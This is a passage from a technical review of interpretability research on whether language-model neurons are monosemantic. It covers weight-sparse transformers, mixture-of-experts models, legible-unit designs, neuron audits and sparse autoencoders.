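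All of these networks kept some mixed neurons, each of which responded to most of the features. There was about one per input dimension (33 neurons for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). In the cleanest networks, Jermyn and colleagues could explain what these neurons do, but only as a group. Together they pass on a rough copy of the input, which adjusts how confident the network is in its output.

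These results depend on having many neurons. The networks that started with negative biases had slightly lower loss than the others when they had more than 512 neurons, but slightly higher loss when they had 256 to 512. Giving each feature its own neuron takes eight neurons per input dimension here, while GPT-2 XL has four per dimension in each layer. Having too many features active at once also prevents this separation, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left with about 128 active features in 64 dimensions.

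Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation that extra neurons need by removing connections at random before training. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that a dense layer using the same computation did better.

### Setting most weights to zero

Random connections may have been the wrong ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) selected connections during training. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream has little opportunity to mix features. Most of the models had eight layers and a width of 2,048, and they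 were trained only on Python code.

A matrix full of zeros is one of the settings that an ordinary transformer's weights can take. The method therefore mostly restricts which settings training may choose, and changes the architecture relatively little. (It does make some changes. For instance, a filter sets about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the model.)

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They put an on-off switch on every neuron, every attention channel and every read from or write to a residual coordinate, then trained the switches to keep the loss low with as few units on as possible. A switched-off unit takes its average value on every token. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds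 to a probability of roughly 86 per cent for the right answer. The score is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining units.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the model did depend on the circuit.

### How a sparse model closes a string

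A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the team also worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. The simplest, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether the model closes a Python string with a single or double quote.

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on an opening quote of either kind. A second neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
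2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which determines how much attention each token receives. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, which is what the head copies from that token.
3. The head's query at the last token, which it compares with the keys, is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening quote.
4. The head adds the copied signal to the last token's residual stream. A positive signal favours a double quote and a negative one favours a single quote.

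If the comparison gives 5 for the opening quote and 0 for each of 19 other tokens, the opening quote receives 89 per cent of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.89 for a double quote and −0.89 for a single quote, and the sign determines the answer.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes had exactly one meaning across all the training data.

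Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later attention head checks whether the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. The complete model made this mistake, not just the extracted circuit, and so did dense models of similar ability. This meets the standard for "readable" fairly well, since the description predicted behaviour on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

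Circuits for more complex tasks were messier. A concept was often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition within small groups of nodes may be useful to any model, or their models may still be too narrow, with thousands of units per layer compared with millions in large sparse autoencoders.

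*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a similar test to single weights. In weight-sparse models, including one from Gao and colleagues, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had their own explanation, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially explained, so the figure for nonzero weights is more informative.

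### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. This is this section's strongest evidence for the view that clean models are possible but require too much computation.

Much of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. By Gao and colleagues' figures, an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on suitable blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training must also compute an update for every weight that is currently zero, since any of them might need to become nonzero. The team expects better methods to reduce the inefficiency but not eliminate it. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring between arbitrary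 pairs of units.

At a fixed width, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduces both circuit size and loss, because training can choose from more possible connections. However, the team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Widening also takes more computation, because ordinary hardware processes the zero weights too. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights to process.

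### Experts that see part of the text

A kind of sparsity that takes less computation is already standard in large language models. A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Nearly all the weights can be nonzero, but the model uses only a fraction of them for any one token. Developers adopted the design to save computation, but it might also reduce mixing, since each neuron processes only some of the text.

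Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy models that compress and reconstruct a list of features. As they divided a fixed total number of dimensions among more experts, superposition fell. The dense model reconstructed the features better, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The paper's suggestion that mixture-of-experts models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" therefore holds at best when there are many experts. The paper uses "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap less, not that they line up with neurons.

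Monet, an earlier design by Park and colleagues, takes the division much further. Chaudhari and colleagues say it has about as many experts as there are tokens in the vocabulary, which is meant to let people edit a model's abilities by controlling which experts are active. They also mention MoE-X, which uses wide ReLU experts and a router that favours sparse activations.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) has the best evidence from full-sized models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee compared 12 existing mixture-of-experts and dense models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX, they picked the neuron whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. They trained a simple classifier on that neuron alone, then on the best 2, 4 and so on up to 64. If a concept has its own neuron, the extra neurons should improve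 the classifier only slightly.

In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did nearly as well as many, while dense models with the same number of active parameters did much worse with one neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that use a smaller share of their experts had cleaner neurons. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

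Part of this advantage may come from the method. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They began with 5,000 tokens per concept and kept a quarter of the routed ones for testing, so an expert that receives 6 per cent of tokens has about 80 test tokens, which makes its score noisy. They then reported the best expert in the best layer, and the highest of hundreds or thousands of noisy scores will tend to be too high. A neuron with a good score detects a concept reliably in the sample, but it could still have a rarer second job.

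Herbst and colleagues conclude that whole experts are a better unit than neurons. They had a language model label hundreds of experts, and many did a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

### Units that are legible by design

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) restricts what a unit can compute. Each feed-forward unit combines two detectors, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. Its output is either A × B, meaning "A and B", or A × (1 − B), meaning "A but not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.1, the first gives 0.09 and the second 0.81. The attention blocks use similar units for the information they move.

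A detector is easiest to read if its value v is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v), which is largest at 0.5. This killed most of the detectors. Averaged over many tokens, the penalty equals

mean × (1 − mean) − variance

A detector that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the others has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. But a detector stuck at 1 also has a penalty of zero, and training reaches that state more easily. Only 2 per cent of the feed-forward detectors were still both decisive and responsive to the input. Oskin then added a penalty for detectors that barely vary, which raised the share to 25 per cent. Letting each unit blend its logical operation with an ordinary GeLU raised it to 78 per cent.

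Oskin reports that the models perform about as well as a conventional one. They have 125 million parameters, and each result comes from a single training run. The 78 per cent figure is also somewhat fragile, because many detectors vary barely enough to count, and the share can move by tens of percentage points between checkpoints.

More importantly, a decisive detector need not have a single meaning. A detector that outputs 1 for cats and cars and 0 for everything else would count towards the 78 per cent. When Oskin looked at which tokens the feed-forward units promote, only 38.7 per cent of the units had a nameable category, though the true share may be higher because the method works poorly in the middle layers. Features tied to particular tokens tended to have a single unit each, while abstract concepts were spread over many units, increasingly so in deeper layers. So the model still seems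 to use superposition for the concepts people probably most want to find.

### Does the price rise with size?

None of these attempts has produced a capable transformer in which every neuron has one job, so they don't refute premise 2 in its strictest form. But the amount of mixing varied greatly with the activation function, the starting biases and the number of nonzero weights. Jermyn and colleagues even found clean and mixed networks with the same architecture and loss. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the architecture fixes how mixed the neurons are, although a small amount of mixing may be unavoidable or at least useful.

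The evidence on scale is mixed. Softmax linear units helped less in the 50-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones, and without LayerNorm the loss of performance grew with size. Weight-sparse models improve as they get wider, but the largest readable ones are still tiny. Oskin tested only one size. Mixture-of-experts models are the only clear case where a design that developers already want for other reasons also produces cleaner neurons. If Herbst and colleagues are right, the trend towards using a smaller share of the experts should make neurons cleaner still. However, the test of whether a neuron has only one job was weakest for these models.

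More general research hasn't settled whether clean neurons hurt performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved a model and another in which monosemanticity rose with the model's capacity. When Cammarata retrained versions of InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to the architecture, the last layer became cleaner, which also suggests that clean neurons and good performance need not conflict, at least for images.

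### A clean twin for an ordinary model

A model that is easy to read but too expensive to deploy might still help people read a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two at every layer with a pair of small networks, which they call a bridge. One network converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. The training loss penalizes inaccurate conversion. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that starts in one model and finishes in the other.

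The team tested the bridges on the quote task, using a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse twin. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. In the twin, they changed the residual coordinate that represents the quote type to its value for a single quote. They then used a bridge to convert that change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions again shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

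So a readable part of the twin can identify a direction that matters in the dense model. Two hand-picked coordinates don't show that the models work alike throughout, and a twin could match a dense model's predictions while computing some of them differently. The bracket mistake is encouraging because it also appeared in dense models that had no bridge to the sparse one. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different seeds.

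A full twin of a frontier model would be far too expensive at current prices. Gao and colleagues propose training a twin only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would cost much less but leave the rest of the dense model uninterpreted.

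## How many neurons in current language models are really mixed?

Researchers who try to train cleaner models assume that the neurons of ordinary models are badly mixed, but estimates of how badly vary widely. In 2023, a project at OpenAI counted about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. In 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, estimated that about 70 per cent of them have one main meaning. The model's weights had not changed, so the difference must come from the tools and what people counted.

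### One neuron, several answers

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to sailing ships and weakly to many other things. In every 1,000 tokens, one refers to a ship and produces an activation of 5, while 100 unrelated tokens produce 0.5 each. The neuron is off for the other 899. The share of its activity that concerns ships depends on how one measures activity.

| Measure | Share that concerns ships |
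|---|---|
| The 20 most active texts in a large collection | 100% |
| Tokens with at least half the maximum activation | 100% |
| Squared activation, added up over all tokens | 50% |
| The top tenth of active tokens | 10% |
| Activation, added up over all tokens | 9% |
| All active tokens, counted equally | 1% |

There is a good reason to consider each row. For a ship, the neuron adds ten times as much of its output vector to the residual stream as for any weak token, so later layers may mainly use the strongest activations. But the weak activations are a hundred times as common, and across many neurons they could add up to an important effect.

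Probes and interventions provide two other kinds of evidence that don't fit in the table. Probing starts from a concept and looks for the neurons that best detect it. This can find clean neurons, but it doesn't estimate what share of all neurons are clean. An intervention changes a neuron's activation and measures the effect on the model's output. If a neuron holds the year in "The year after 1998 is", replacing its activation with the value it takes for 1985 should change the answer from 1999 to 1986. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of polysemantic that combines such interventions with strong activation for both concepts. Under that definition, the ship neuron isn't polysemantic, regardless of its weak activations.

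### Early layers and middle layers

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and their co-authors looked for neurons that detect particular concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose more than 100 features in ten categories, such as the language of a document, the tense of a verb and the occupation of a named person. For each feature, they trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons from a layer, a method they call sparse probing. Herbst and colleagues later applied a similar test to mixture-of-experts models.

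Many neurons in the early layers were mixed. For instance, the models represented the phrase "social security" through a combination of neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. Such a combination can still identify a phrase precisely. If three neurons each respond to a random 2 per cent of phrases, only about eight phrases in a million activate all three.

The first quarter of the layers also had large weights and negative biases, which toy models use to implement superposition. This suggested that these layers use much more superposition than the rest, but the evidence is weak by itself. Gurnee and colleagues later found the same pattern in universal neurons, which they expected to be less mixed than most.

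In the middle layers, the team found neurons that seemed dedicated to a broader context, such as "this is Python code". They did not call these neurons monosemantic, and wrote that the available methods could not yet support firm conclusions. One reason is the choice of comparison texts. If the dataset for a politician probe contains only politicians' names and random tokens, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people.

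A test can also make a neuron look more specialised than it is when the feature being tested is rare in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active on 95 per cent of Python texts and 2 per cent of other texts. In a test set that is half Python, 98 per cent of the texts that activate it are Python. If Python makes up 1 per cent of ordinary text, only 32 per cent of the ordinary texts that activate it are Python, and the rest may or may not have anything in common.

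On average, features needed fewer neurons in the larger models. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, others split into finer ones, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

### What the 2 per cent counted

For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023, GPT-4 did the work of both the person who describes a neuron and the person who checks the description:

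1. GPT-4 saw texts on which a neuron was active, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. Given only that explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at each token of some text.
3. The score measured how well the predicted activations correlated with the real ones.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them, about a third of one per cent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The better-known figure of 1.7 per cent, about 5,200 neurons, comes from what Cammarata calls the project's most generous measure, which presumably used a lower threshold or more lenient scoring.

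Both figures count neurons that GPT-4 managed to explain, not neurons with one meaning. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things equally often and equally strongly, a perfect description of one of them gives a correlation of about 0.71. If a neuron responds to only one thing but its description is four times too broad, such as "boats" for a neuron that responds only to sailing ships, the correlation is 0.5. The neuron with one meaning therefore scores lower than the neuron with two.

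Poor explanations probably lowered the scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and that average scores rose when more capable models wrote the explanations. Scores also rose when OpenAI changed the activation function of the model under study, so the neurons affected the scores too.

Human raters also struggled that year to interpret neurons in a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the rubric, which according to Cammarata meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis. But all of a one-layer model's neurons are in its first layer, and sparse probing suggests that early neurons are the most mixed.

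### The 2026 audits

Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026 on the website of his employer, Goodfire. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. Goodfire also has an obvious interest in good news about interpretability. IBTimes UK says investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February. These are reasons to want the details behind the figures, though they don't make the figures wrong.

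| Model | Unit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba | Neuron pole | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood |
| GPT-2 XL | Neuron | About 70% have one main meaning |
| InceptionV1 with an improved architecture | Neuron in the last layer | 99 to 100% are easy to interpret |

The GPT-2 XL figure comes from Hindustan Times, which reports that Cammarata interpreted a random sample of 500 neurons with the help of modern AI tools. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. Errors of judgement could be much larger, since Cammarata had a hypothesis about what he would find.

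Cammarata's summary of the preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B gives the percentages but not the sample size or who or what judged the poles. He reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and for models with trillions of parameters such as Kimi K3, and promises more detail in a companion paper. In November 2026, neither that paper nor an independent replication seemed to be available. *Neurons Are All You Need* (2026), which appeared that month, cites the essay's main idea as a conjecture.

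When Cammarata retrains the image model InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers are still messy. He followed the least legible neurons he could find in these layers and says they had expanded to respond to reasonable, related features, so he doesn't regard even these neurons as arbitrary.

Counting poles instead of whole neurons raises the figure for Qwen3-32B. If each pole independently had a 90 per cent chance of having one main job, both poles would have one in only 81 per cent of neurons, and the two jobs could still be unrelated. Counting poles separately makes almost no difference in GPT-2 XL, because its activation function never goes below about −0.17.

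There is a mathematical case for splitting gated neurons. When such a neuron is strongly active, SiLU(g · x) is close to g · x, so the activation is roughly

(g · x)(u · x) = ((g + u) · x)²/4 − ((g − u) · x)²/4

The direction g + u produces positive activations, and g − u produces negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that the two directions are nearly perpendicular in the models they studied. The poles therefore detect different things, so describing them separately is reasonable, though it doubles the number of descriptions. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. The 2 to 4 per cent that nobody understands would be 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

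### Is "one main job" too generous?

Nanda objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and Cammarata's wording does leave a lot of room for interpretation. Under it, a pole with one main function may also have minor related ones, and closely related idioms in two languages may count as one meaning or two. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron "with a few grouped meanings".

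He largely concedes that the number is rough. The share depends on the threshold for weak activations, on depth and on what one counts as a single thing, and he writes that he kept a figure only because early reviewers felt lost without one. He doesn't think much in interpretability depends on it. He cares more about why things share a neuron. In the sets he has examined most closely, which he warns were fairly small, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, at least in their strong activations. The 90 and 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B add up to the same figure.

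That reply is reasonable if the question is whether networks pack unrelated things together. It is less satisfying for reading a model, because a neuron with three related meanings still needs a description that covers all three, and a reader has to know which meaning applies to a given text.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a much stricter criterion. It scores a unit by the largest share of the unit's examples that one interpretation directly explains, and examples that are only loosely related in topic don't count. If 15 of the 20 strongest examples for Cammarata's "iy" neuron contained those letters and the other five contained the phrase "do it yourself", the strict score for "contains iy" would be 0.75. In Cammarata's terms, the same neuron would have one main job and a related offshoot, so it would belong in the 90 per cent.

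Cammarata writes that meanings sit together because they are similar from the network's point of view. This is circular if the only evidence of similarity is that the meanings share a neuron, because then no neuron could count as an arbitrary mixture. To test whether the meanings are related, researchers could list the two they found in each of 100 neurons, shuffle the second meanings among the neurons, and ask people who don't know which pairs are real whether each pair is related. If people called 90 per cent of the real pairs related but only 10 per cent of the shuffled ones, that would be good evidence that meanings sharing a neuron tend to be related. The evidence would be weak if they called 70 per cent of the shuffled pairs related, since they would be finding connections between most meanings paired at random.

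Some of the descriptions are specific enough to test easily. One neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Few texts fit that description, so if it predicts which new texts activate the neuron, that is unlikely to be luck.

The jump from 1.7 per cent in 2023 to 90 per cent in 2026 is also not a like-for-like comparison, as thezvi notes. The GPT-2 XL audit raised the estimate for that one model from 1.7 to 70 per cent, so cleaner neurons in newer models could account for at most the remaining 20 points. Even those may partly reflect the switch from neurons to poles. Given the higher estimates, many neurons that seemed impossible to describe in 2023 probably had a describable main function that GPT-4 failed to find.

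### The weak end of the range

Cammarata says that a neuron's weaker activations are mostly on things related to what activates it strongly. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came from texts where the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the text before each token.

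Shabalin and Piotrowski tested weak activations more systematically with a sort eval, which checks whether a judge can tell one unit's examples from another's. They compared neuron poles in one layer of Gemma 3 4B with the units of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate an MLP block using many rarely active units. The poles scored about as well as the transcoder's units when only the strongest examples were used. When the examples came from the whole range of activation, the poles' scores fell noticeably more than those of the transcoder's units.

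Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons are polysemantic over a broad range, and they describe the weaker activations as forming several coherent clusters. This is compatible with Cammarata's account if the clusters are related offshoots, and with superposition if they aren't. Another of their results fits the idea that a neuron has one main function and some extra ones. Some transcoder units have almost the same input and output weights as one neuron, but the typical one is active only about a third as often as that neuron.

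The weak activations matter together, but a fixed correction can make up for most of their effect on predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only about the 50 strongest pole activations at each token in a layer and removed the rest, Gemma 3 4B's predictions got much worse. They then trained a single matrix to correct the pruned layer's output, which brought the predictions closer to the original model's than replacing the MLP with transcoders did. The corrected layer still reconstructed the original layer's output much less accurately than the transcoder did, and some of what it missed could matter on unusual text that the tests did not cover.

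### Rare phrases

Neurons still seem to handle some kinds of feature badly. On 113 standard classification tasks, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that sparse probes did at least as well with neurons as with transcoder units in all eight comparisons. In their next test, on 1,500 two-word phrases, neurons scored an average of 0.988, where 1 means every example with the phrase ranks above every example without it and 0.5 is chance. That average makes it seem as if most phrases have a neuron.

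But the text that most strongly activated each chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder units, it did 75.6 per cent of the time. A neuron can score highly for a phrase and still respond more strongly to other text because the phrase is rare. With a score of 0.988, about 1.2 per cent of the other examples activate the neuron more strongly than a typical occurrence of the phrase. If the same held in ordinary text, and the phrase appeared once in 100,000 tokens, about 1,200 other tokens would activate the neuron more strongly.

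Gurnee, Nanda and their co-authors found something similar for "social security" in 2023, so better tools and newer models haven't eliminated the mixing of rare phrases. The amount of mixing varies by model. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the top text contained the phrase in 20.1 per cent of cases.

Studies designed to split neurons tend to find several parts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language-model agents to break a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions and then groups similar conditions. One version of the method found an average of about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. That count depends on how similar two conditions must be before the method merges them, so the five groups may not be five unrelated functions. *DUNE* (2026) also divides a neuron into subunits, each with its own description. With either method, someone must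 still judge how the parts relate to determine whether they belong to one idea.

Intervention studies give different results. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports thousands of small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that support a common computation, such as grammatical agreement, copying or arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient by the study's tests in at least one layer. This is evidence about what groups of neurons do, more than about whether each neuron has a single meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits traced through neurons are as sparse as those traced through the directions of sparse autoencoders, which would be surprising if every neuron were an arbitrary mixture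 of meanings.

Premise 1, that neurons respond to unrelated features, therefore looks well supported for early layers and rare phrases. It looks much weaker than it did in 2023 for strong activations in the later layers of current models. The evidence on weak activations is still inconclusive.

### A test that would settle most of it

The dispute would be easier to resolve if both sides had to make predictions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable test, though for sparse autoencoder directions rather than neurons. One language model writes an explanation of a unit from its strongest examples. A second model receives three new texts, one with low, one with medium and one with high activation, and ranks them by activation using only the explanation. Random guessing gets the whole order right one time in six.

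For neurons, the test could work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of poles from every layer, and publish the list before anyone looks at them.
2. Let Cammarata, Nanda or anyone else describe each pole with whatever tools they like, using one half of a text collection.
3. Fix the descriptions, then have people or models who have seen nothing else predict activations on the other half. The new texts should include strong, medium and weak activations as well as texts on which the pole is off.
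4. Compare the accuracy of a one-sentence description with that of a description in several parts. If the extra parts hardly help, the pole has one job. If they help a lot, it has more than one, and the shuffled pairs can show whether the jobs are related.

The fourth step is important because a low score can result from either a mixed neuron or a bad description. The 2023 scores had this problem.

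The test also needs baselines. Giving the predictor descriptions of other poles in the same layer would show how much it can get right without information specific to the pole being tested. Asking people to interpret random directions in the layer, and the neurons of an untrained network, would show how often they find a meaning where there probably isn't one.

Testing the audit on artificial mixtures would be even more useful. Researchers could add the activations of two unrelated poles, present the sum as if it came from one pole, and measure how often the audit passes it as having one main job. Suppose the audit passes every clean pole and half of the artificial mixtures. If 90 per cent of real poles passed, that would mean about 80 per cent of real poles are clean. If the audit passed 80 per cent of the mixtures instead, the same 90 per cent would mean that only half of real poles are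 clean.

A readable unit needs predictable effects as well as predictable activations, so the predictors should also say which next tokens will become more or less likely when someone switches the pole off. Otherwise a description could pass even if it got the effect backwards, which can easily happen with the GPT-2 neuron that suppresses years.

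## Can a model be read in units other than neurons?

Even if most neurons were too mixed to read, the argument for a structural limit would still depend on premise 3, that no other unit is readable. The main candidates for a readable unit are the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

Anthropic turned to autoencoders after trying to train models in which each neuron responds to only one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet single neurons still responded to several features. The paper explains why with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D. The features never occur together, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token correctly but has to guess among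 three tokens the rest of the time, which gives an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69, because the model always guesses between just two tokens.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic. Their argument supports premise 2 more directly than the theorems about width do, but it still depends on the model having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, one for each feature, the toy model's loss would be zero and a mixed neuron would have no advantage.

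### How a sparse autoencoder works

Training an autoencoder leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream halfway through. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoder processes each recorded vector x in two steps:

1. The encoder computes one number for every direction on the list: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ).
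2. The decoder multiplies each direction dᵢ by its number and adds up the results: x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over the recorded vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which makes it expensive to use many directions at once, and λ sets how expensive.

Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the autoencoder has to rewrite x = (3, 4). It can use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or 5 of the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Both reproduce x exactly, so training favours the third direction alone because its penalty is smaller.

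The penalty also makes the numbers too small. With λ = 1, the loss in this example is lowest with 4.5 of the third direction instead of 5, because this adds only 0.25 of error and reduces the penalty by 0.5. Many newer autoencoders replace the L1 penalty. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps every number above a learned threshold.

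Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak method for finding such lists over more powerful ones. They worried that a stronger method, applied to the activations, could recover features that the model itself cannot use.

### Labelling and testing the directions

The autoencoder doesn't provide meanings for the directions, so researchers usually label them much as OpenAI labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model writes descriptions, then tests them by using them to predict activations.

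A good description of a direction should be specific, meaning that the concept it names is present whenever the direction is active. Ideally the direction is also sensitive, meaning that it is active whenever the concept is present. Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers need a representative sample of everything the concept covers. In 2024, Anthropic's team used Claude to filter texts for this purpose and found some evidence that several directions together cover a broad topic.

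Neither test shows that the model uses the direction. Researchers check this by setting its number to zero, or fixing it at a high value, and looking at what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues found a direction that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and other mistakes in code. When they fixed it at three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they fixed it at a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. The description "errors in code" therefore predicted both when the direction was active and what changing it did, so the direction meets the requirement for being "readable".

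### From 512 neurons to millions of directions

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly analysed one with 4,096 directions, 168 of which were never active.

One direction responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the direction is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1, and the most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found the same kind of spread in general. About 4 per cent of directions could be explained with one neuron and another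 4 per cent with two to ten, while the other 92 per cent were spread more widely.

One team member rated directions and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median score was 12 for directions and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude used a description of each direction or neuron to pick out the tokens that unit makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for directions and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

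Templeton and colleagues then scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82 per cent of the directions they checked in the smallest of their three dictionaries (lists of directions), no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the direction above 0.3. A random sample of 100 directions was again easier to describe than 100 random neurons.

The gap may be smaller than these ratings suggest, because if Cammarata's audits are right, the tools of 2023 rated neurons far too low. But old tools probably don't explain the whole gap, since transcoder units also did better than neurons on weak activations and rare phrases in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests.

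### What the dictionaries miss

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found directions for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own direction depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah infers from this that most of a model's features may be too rare for anyone to extract. The largest dictionary has directions for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, and probably more. Olah calls these rare features "dark matter".

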